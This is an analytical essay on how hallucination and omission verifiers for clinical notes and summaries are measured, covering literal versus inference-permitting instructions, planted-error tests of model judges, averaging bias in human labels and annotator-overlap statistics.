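In the published example, a man has burning stomach pain after meals and at night. He has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months, and his father had ulcers. The doctor stops the ibuprofen and orders a test for a bacterium that can cause ulcers, but doesn't name a diagnosis.

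| Claim | Basis in the transcript | Literal verdict | Verdict allowing inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea without emesis | Nausea but no vomiting | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Takes lisinopril | Takes Zestril, a brand of lisinopril | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Peptic ulcer disease | Symptoms, ibuprofen, family history and the test | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Alert, in no acute distress | Nobody says this | Hallucinated | Supported |
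| Consider a specialist referral if symptoms persist | Nobody says this | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Allergic to sulfonamides | The allergy is to penicillin | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% under the literal instructions and 9.1% under the others. Human annotators put it at 10.4%.

The literal rule is much stricter than most definitions of faithfulness. "Emesis" is the medical word for vomiting, so substituting one for the other would be faithful under Maynez and colleagues' definition, which allows paraphrase. Some of the drop from 35% to 9% therefore comes from correcting an unusually strict instruction rather than from allowing clinical reasoning.

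The second verifier also received entries from databases of medical terms, diagnoses and drug names, and it checked each claim against facts from all four parts of the note. The first verifier could reject a mention of the penicillin allergy in the plan because the allergy belonged to another part. Vachhani and colleagues made all these changes at once, so the contribution of permitted inference is unknown.

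A third verifier that accepted paraphrases but not inferences would have helped to separate these effects. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) uses a rule of this kind. It accepts exact quotations and faithful paraphrases, but counts unsupported causal inferences and diagnoses absent from the source as hallucinations. It would accept "emesis" and reject "peptic ulcer disease". (It also rejects medically false statements, so it combines faithfulness with truth.)

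### Is the lower rate right?

The main evidence for the lower rate is that it is close to the human rate. But the two rates can be close even if the verifier and the annotators flag different claims. Suppose the annotators flag 10 claims out of 100 and the verifier flags 9 of the other 90. Their rates differ by one percentage point, yet they never agree on an error, and kappa is about −0.10.

Vachhani and colleagues don't report agreement on individual claims, how many people annotated the notes, or how often the annotators agreed with each other. They thank one doctor for checking the notes. They work for Augnito, a clinical documentation vendor with an interest in low hallucination rates.

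The sample note contains errors that the study doesn't discuss. It gives the man's age as 54, which nobody mentioned. He said the pain "sometimes" wakes him, but the note has "frequently". It also lists a "15 pack-year history" of smoking. Pack-years are packs smoked per day multiplied by years of smoking, but he said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years, not how much.

The study lists two fabrications that both verifiers rejected, the sulfonamide allergy and a family history of colorectal cancer, to show that the second verifier still catches real errors. Neither fabrication is in the sample note as printed.

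Some of the permitted inferences are also doubtful. The study accepts "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but nobody measures vital signs in the transcript. It also treats ordering a blood test for a patient with classic symptoms of diabetes as a valid inference, although its own rules forbid tests that nobody mentioned. A later reader of the note could think the doctor had ordered the test.

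Other verifiers permit different inferences. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) publish a prompt that their company uses to check clinical notes. It also permits considerable rewording, such as expanding "heart sounds clear" to "no murmurs, gallops, or rubs", but it forbids presupposing a diagnosis that the doctor is still investigating. In its example, a doctor orders heart tests for a patient who has had chest pain for perhaps a year. A note that says "stable angina" is wrong because the tests are meant to find out whether that is the cause. By the same reasoning, "peptic ulcer disease" would probably be wrong too. An instruction to allow clinically valid inference does not settle such cases unless it specifies how certain the doctor must have been.

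Evidence from other groups supports only part of the result. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. This fits the idea that automated verifiers flag more than clinicians do, but clinicians can also miss errors. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which ten outside clinicians judged whether a verifier's flags were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on Gwet's AC1. With agreement that low, different annotators might not have arrived at 10.4%.

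The literal rate includes synonyms, so it is clearly too high as a measure of errors that matter. The lower rate is more plausible, but nobody has shown that the remaining 9% are the errors that matter. The fourfold difference between the two rates also makes results from different studies hard to compare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarization, notes that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that range may come from differences in the instructions rather than the models.

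### Why checking each statement misses omissions

Both of Vachhani and colleagues' verifiers start from the claims in the note, so neither can detect a fact that the note leaves out. Suppose a note makes 20 claims, including one about a penicillin allergy, and the transcript supports them all. Deleting the allergy leaves 19 supported claims, so the score stays at 100%. Detecting the omission requires a separate completeness test, which starts from the transcript and checks whether each important fact appears in the note.

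A language model that reads the whole transcript and note might still notice a missing fact. Fox and colleagues tested this by planting single errors in notes and comparing how often model judges detected each kind.

### Planting the errors

The researchers first needed notes with nothing important missing. Two public collections pair consultations with notes by clinicians, but all 98 notes they examined differed materially from their transcripts, usually by omitting facts. The researchers had a model list the facts in each transcript without seeing the note. After three further model checks of the list, a model repaired the note to match it. On consultations that already had lists written by people, this method recovered 646 of 650 facts. The repairs were less reliable, as 17 of the 98 notes still failed the strictest check.

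Each test pair consists of a repaired note and a copy with one error:

| Planted error | What changes in the copy | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The note gains an unsupported statement | 95 |
| Change | A statement becomes wrong | 107 |
| Complete omission | A fact disappears everywhere | 150 |
| Partial omission, fragment left | The main statement goes but part of the fact remains | 86 |
| Partial omission, restatement left | The main statement goes but the note repeats the fact elsewhere | 57 |

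Removing a fact completely was hard because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in a note, such as under both the examination and the assessment. For the newest pairs, a model located every mention of a fact before any text was deleted. Two models from different families then checked that the intended text was gone, that no other fact had disappeared and that the note still read naturally. A third check was used to settle disagreements. Only 71 of 126 complete omissions passed, compared with 114 of 151 partial ones, and the researchers discarded the rest.

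All the additions and changes and some of the omissions came from an earlier version of the dataset, which could make the two groups differ in difficulty. But when the researchers used only the newest omissions, the gap between the groups grew slightly.

The validation relies heavily on models. One of the researchers, a physician, checked a small sample, but no outside clinician has confirmed that the planted omissions are documentation failures. This matters because a concise note can properly leave out some facts.

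### What the judges detected

The simplest judge gave a yes-or-no answer on whether the transcript supported everything in the note. Another scored the note from 0 to 10 for both support and completeness, and a score of 7 or below counted as a flag. The table shows the share of notes each judge flagged.

| Judge | Notes with an addition or change | Notes with an omission | Clean notes |
|---|---|---|---|
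| GPT model, support only | 84.0% | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| GPT model, support and completeness | 58.7% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, support only | 92.6% | 13.0% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, support and completeness | 90.9% | 19.9% | 2.1% |

The GPT model flagged notes with an omission about as often as clean ones. Gemini did better, but it missed four fifths of the omissions even when prompted about completeness.

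Adding the word "complete" to a criterion is therefore not enough to make a model detect omissions reliably. When the GPT model gave a yes-or-no verdict on both support and completeness, it flagged 40.3% of the notes with an omission but also 31.8% of the clean ones. It flagged more notes of both kinds than before without becoming much better at telling them apart.

In an easier test, the researchers checked whether the judge scored the flawed note in each pair lower than the other note. A tie counted as half a correct answer, and guessing would give 50%. The best of the eight basic designs, which averaged eight scores for support and completeness, scored the flawed note lower in 93.9% of pairs with an addition or change. For omissions, it did so in 69.0% of pairs when the fact was completely gone, 60.7% when a fragment remained and 52.6% when a restatement remained.

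Whether the facts in the last group count as missing is debatable, because the note still states them elsewhere. But they were nearly always under a different heading, where a hurried reader might not look.

### Listing the facts first

Detection improved when the researchers changed the procedure. In their main method, a model lists the important facts from the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes weak entries and grades how much each fact matters. The judge then decides whether the note contains each fact, and the method flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing.

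This flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the clean ones. The other successful method used a single prompt, written by an automatic optimizer, to have the model list the transcript's facts and check each one. With enough room to reason, it flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the clean ones. It found 53.3% of the complete omissions, 27.9% of those with a fragment left and 7.0% of those with a restatement left. The main method found none of those with a restatement left.

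The single prompt cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the main method, but it returned only a score. The main method identifies the missing fact, so a clinician can check one detail, such as an allergy, instead of rereading the whole transcript.

The list of facts explained only part of the improvement. On a smaller set of notes, a judge that gave one overall score ranked 57.0% of the omission pairs correctly. Giving it the list raised this to 63.4%, and having it decide on each fact separately raised it to 78.6%.

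The rule for combining the verdicts also mattered. A typical list had about 38 facts, so one missing fact lowered the share present by less than three percentage points. On the smaller set, flagging notes with a low share of facts present found 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact found 20.6% with the same verdicts and false alarm rate.

One could object that the main method resembles how the researchers built the test, since both start by listing facts from the transcript. The researchers respond that a simpler fact-checking method with different prompts ranked the pairs about as well. The physician among them also reviewed ten notes on which the main method and the best basic judge disagreed, without knowing which method had produced which judgment, and agreed with the main method on all ten. However, he designed the study, and the company sells evaluation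 tools.

Results were less clear-cut on real notes. The researchers tested 261 notes from three commercial products, including 87 in which an earlier check had confirmed an omission. The main method flagged 51.7% of those 87, but also 22.4% of the notes in which the earlier check had found no errors. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. With a stricter threshold, it flagged 32.2% and 5.2%. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier check missed.

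Checking only whether the transcript's facts appear in the note has the opposite weakness. Adding an invented diagnosis doesn't remove any real fact, so it needn't lower the share of facts present. Ranking by that share was correct for only 66.1% of the pairs with an addition or change, compared with 93.9% for the best basic judge. A verifier that has to find both kinds of error needs to check in both directions.

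### Two kinds of error, each graded for risk

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), had doctors check 450 notes in both directions. The notes came from 18 experiments with 25 consultations each. Most of the experiments tested different ways of having GPT-4 write the notes.

Two doctors reviewed each note. They checked every sentence of the note against the transcript and marked it as a hallucination if they found no evidence for it. They then marked any clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note left out. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and "minor" otherwise. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

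| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (16.7% of errors) |

The omission rate is a little over twice the hallucination rate, but the two rates have different denominators. The average note contained 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations, a ratio of nine to one. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm. This is true of a single hallucination compared with a single omission, but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

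The rates are averages over all 18 experiments, which apparently include one set of notes written by clinicians, so they don't describe any single system. The article doesn't report how often the two doctors agreed. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which was developing a product of this kind.

Asgari and colleagues' framework divides hallucinations into four types: fabrications, reversals of a clinical fact, mixed-up topics and speculation about causes. Its definition of the last type conflicts with Vachhani and colleagues' rule, which permits the inference that ibuprofen caused the man's ulcer. Under the framework, that inference is a hallucination unless the transcript explicitly supports it.

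For major errors, the researchers also estimated clinical risk with a method adapted from the certification of medical devices. It combines how often an error occurs, on a five-step scale from very low to very high, with how much harm it could do, which two of the researchers scored on a scale from minor injury or inconvenience to the death of several people. Errors of the same type can differ widely in harm, since a fabricated detail may be trivial unless it is something like a drug dose, where the error could be fatal.

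Counting omissions separately changed which prompts looked best. A revised prompt produced slightly more hallucinations than the original, most of them minor, but fewer major and minor omissions. A verifier that checked only whether the transcript supported each statement would have rated the original prompt higher.

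## Averaging bias: what human labels of whole summaries measure

A verifier scored on its agreement with human annotators loses points when it finds a real error that they missed. A few random oversights would matter little when comparing verifiers. But if annotators consistently accept the same kind of mistake, the scores favour verifiers that accept it too.

Under the usual strict rule, a single unfaithful sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* tests the researchers' suspicion that people who give one label to a whole summary go by their overall impression instead, and pass it if most of it is right.

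### Two ways to combine sentence labels

The researchers had language models, which they call judges, label each sentence 1 for faithful or 0 for unfaithful, then combined the labels in two ways. The minimum is 0 if any sentence in the summary is unfaithful, as the strict rule requires. The mean is the share of faithful sentences, like FineSurE's score.

Next they calculated how closely each result follows the human labels, using Pearson correlation. An invented set of four summaries, each three sentences long, shows the idea:

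| Faithful sentences | Minimum | Mean | Strict annotator | Lenient annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

The strict annotator's labels correlate at 1.00 with the minimum and 0.77 with the mean. The lenient annotator's labels correlate at 0.58 with the minimum and 0.89 with the mean. If a benchmark's human labels correlate at least as strongly with the mean as with the minimum, the researchers conclude that the labels don't follow the strict rule.

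This works only if the judge is fairly accurate, because its mistakes hurt the minimum more. One false alarm in a faithful three-sentence summary lowers the mean to 0.67 but the minimum to 0. The researchers' formulas show how much error the test can tolerate. Here they are applied to three-sentence summaries in which 80% of the sentences are faithful and the annotators follow the strict rule perfectly:

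| Sentences the judge gets wrong | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 15% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.46 |

Above about 15%, the mean does better even though the annotators did nothing wrong. The threshold depends on the length of the summaries and the share of faithful sentences, so it varies by benchmark.

### Results on four benchmarks

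The five judges were open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives the correlations for the largest, Qwen3-32B, and the number of judges for which the mean did better.

| Benchmark | Texts | Average sentences | Minimum | Mean | Judges favouring the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN (news) | 1,017 | 3.3 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other (mostly answers to questions) | 644 | 2.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
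| DiverSumm (reports, papers, meetings) | 563 | 8.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval (news) | 20,000 | 3.6 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

On AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, the gaps are much smaller than the margins of error. The researchers' simulation shows that the gap can be small even when labels are very lenient. On AggreFact-CNN, a perfect judge would show a gap of only 0.03 even if 60% of the labels came from passing any summary that was at least half right. This is a good reason not to call these labels strict, but it doesn't show that they are lenient.

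HaluEval has the clearest gap, but nobody labelled those summaries, so the gap isn't evidence about annotators. HaluEval treats the news sites' own summaries as faithful and uses ChatGPT to write unfaithful ones. Some of the sites' summaries end with links or teasers for other articles, which the source article doesn't support.

For 368 of the summaries in AggreFact-CNN, annotators marked individual errors rather than giving an overall impression, and a single mark made the summary unfaithful. If those labels are too lenient, it is more likely because annotators overlooked errors than because they averaged over the summary. The test can't distinguish these two causes. Annotators are more likely to miss every error in a summary with one error than in a summary with three, so overlooking errors would also make the labels follow the mean.

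### How well the researchers checked the judges

To estimate the judges' error rates, the researchers labelled 492 sentences by hand, from 25 randomly chosen texts in each benchmark. They discarded 66 as unclear or incomplete. Qwen3-32B disagreed with their labels on 10% to 14% of the rest, depending on the benchmark. The weakest judge, Llama 3.1 8B, disagreed on 16% to 29%.

The researchers put the threshold at 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other, and found none for the other two benchmarks. Every judge's estimated error rate is below these thresholds, but the samples are too small to be sure that the true rates are. Qwen3-32B's rate on AggreFact-CNN is 12.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 22%. The researchers write that all the intervals lie below the thresholds, but in their table the intervals for all five judges cross the threshold on AggreFact-CNN, and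 three cross it on AggreFact-Other. The AggreFact-Other figures are based on only 28 usable sentences, so Qwen3-32B's 14.3% error rate there amounts to four disagreements.

The researchers did the annotation themselves, knowing what they hoped to find. They worked without seeing the judges' answers or the benchmark's labels, but they don't report how often two of them agreed on the same sentence.

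The thresholds also assume that errors are scattered independently across sentences, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Suppose instead that half of a set of two-sentence texts are entirely faithful and half entirely unfaithful, and that the annotators label all of them correctly. With a judge that gets 20% of sentences wrong, the labels would have a correlation of 0.73 with the mean of the judge's sentence scores and 0.63 with the minimum. The test would report a bias that doesn't exist, even though the judge's error rate is well below the 32.2% limit.

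Something like this may have happened on AggreFact-Other. For two of the five judges, the maximum matched the human labels better than the mean or the minimum did, even though it passes a text if just one sentence is faithful. Annotators are unlikely to have followed such a rule. It seems more likely that the judges raised false alarms on faithful texts.

### Errors that people had passed

The researchers also looked for specific mistakes in the labels. This check is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the thresholds. From each benchmark, they reviewed up to 25 texts that were labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged a sentence.

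| Benchmark | Share of "faithful" texts that all five judges flagged | Flagged sentences confirmed unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

One confirmed error puts Barcelona six points clear in the league, when the source says the manager is six games from winning the title. Others are fragments of web pages, such as an invitation to click for more Manchester United news. A reader could reasonably ignore these fragments when judging whether a summary is faithful.

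The hand review was necessary because agreement among the five judges does not amount to five independent judgments. Three of the judges are versions of Qwen3. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that when judges make the same mistakes, a large panel can provide only as much information as a few independent judges.

The researchers repeated the analysis on two datasets in which people had labelled single sentences. The judges checked each claim in a sentence separately. The mean again matched the human labels better than the minimum did, for all five judges on both datasets. All five judges flagged at least one unsupported claim in 13.9% of the sentences labelled faithful in one dataset and 9.8% in the other. A hand review of 20 of these sentences confirmed errors in only nine. One of the nine described a resolution as passing with "unanimous support", when the source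 says only that "the ayes have it".

Labelling sentences instead of whole summaries therefore doesn't remove the problem, although the judges were also unreliable on sentences, with 11 false alarms out of 20. The researchers didn't measure the judges' error rate on claims, so the correlations for claims are weaker evidence than the nine confirmed errors.

### When the better verifier gets the lower score

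Even if the size of the bias is uncertain, its effect on scores is easy to calculate. Suppose that 50 of 100 summaries have no errors, 20 have one small error and 30 have several, and that annotators reject only the last 30. A verifier that applies the strict rule perfectly also rejects the 20 with one error. It agrees with the annotators on 50 of the 70 summaries they passed and all 30 they rejected, for a balanced accuracy of 86%. A verifier that applies the annotators' more lenient rule but gets a random 10% of each group wrong would score 90%.

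Averaging bias could distort a comparison between long and short lists of error types. If a detailed list helps a verifier catch a wrong date in an otherwise good summary, the verifier's score falls whenever the annotators did not count the error. FineSurE's comparison is less exposed to this bias because FRANK's annotators judged one sentence at a time. FACTAX's scores are for whole summaries, some of them from the same datasets as AggreFact-CNN.

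People are sometimes stricter than model judges. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), two annotators and a model judge checked 741 separate facts for a study of meeting summaries, and the annotators had to give a reason for every label. When the annotators agreed with each other but not with the judge, the judge was too lenient in 87% to 94% of cases, depending on the criterion. People who must justify a verdict on one fact may read more carefully than people who rate a whole summary.

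The choice of annotators can matter more than the unit they label. SummEval, the largest source of summaries in AggreFact-CNN, has ratings of the same 1,600 summaries from three experts and from five crowd workers. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores with both sets of ratings. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers. Random noise doesn't explain the gap, because the crowd workers' combined ratings were reliable. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd workers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did, and using a judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap.

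*Whose Gold?* (2026) therefore recommends that every agreement figure come with a description of the annotators, and that datasets keep each person's labels. For two of the four datasets it examined, the record of who gave which label had been discarded, so groups of annotators could no longer be compared.

### How many items several people should label

Researchers can measure how much annotators disagree only if more than one person labels some of the items. This costs more, so many projects give most items to a single annotator. *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026) examines what can go wrong when two annotators label too few of the same items.

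According to SnipVote's AI-written summary of *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026), an overlap of 5% between pairs of annotators can lead to the wrong decision about whether to use a judge 25% of the time. When the task is to pick the best of ten judges, the choice can be wrong 65% of the time. Picking at random would be wrong 90% of the time, so the labels help, but not much. (The summary doesn't give the difference in quality between the chosen judge and the best one. If the top judges are nearly equal, a wrong choice costs little.)

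The recommended overlap is about 25% for judges that aren't close to the pass mark. In a set of 400 summaries, that means 100 shared items instead of 20. If two annotators agree on 80% of the shared items, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points with 20 items and 8 with 100. Spreading the shared items across the most informative parts of the data can also halve the number of good judges wrongly rejected, compared with random sampling.

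The shared items shouldn't be only the ones on which people disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) shows that selecting such items lowers the measured agreement between people, which makes the judge look better by comparison. When the researchers put a human annotator in the judge's place, that person could also appear to outperform the others. They suggest treating the judge as one more annotator and comparing its agreement with each person to the agreement between each pair of people.

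*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also says that the items in the human-labelled sample should be drawn at random within each condition, and that none of them should have been used to tune the judge's prompt. The PRISM researchers broke the second rule. The guide advises using model judges only where people reach "substantial agreement", which usually means a kappa above 0.60. FRANK's annotators fell just short of that when judging whether a sentence was faithful, and far short when identifying the type of error.

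The guide also rules out any judge whose squared correlation with human ratings is below 0.2 (a correlation of about 0.45). Only one of Qwen3-32B's eight correlations in *Averaging Bias* is that high, even though the model agreed with the researchers on 86% to 90% of individual sentences. A low correlation with labels for whole summaries could be due to either the judge or the labels.

The number of label options also affects how many items people need to label. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a test that uses a modest set of human labels to decide whether a model can replace human annotators. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts it to projects in which each person labels only a few items. In its simulations, good models passed more often when there were more label options, so a binary scheme needs more items to show that a verifier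 is good enough. This is a small drawback of a short list, and labeling more items is much easier than training people to agree on error types.

Agreement between people and the model cannot reveal a bias they share, as *AltRA-Test* acknowledges for every test based on human labels. It is safer to have people label each claim separately, with a reason for each verdict, and then compute the summary's label using the strict rule. The annotators can still miss an error, but they no longer decide how many errors a faithful summary may contain.
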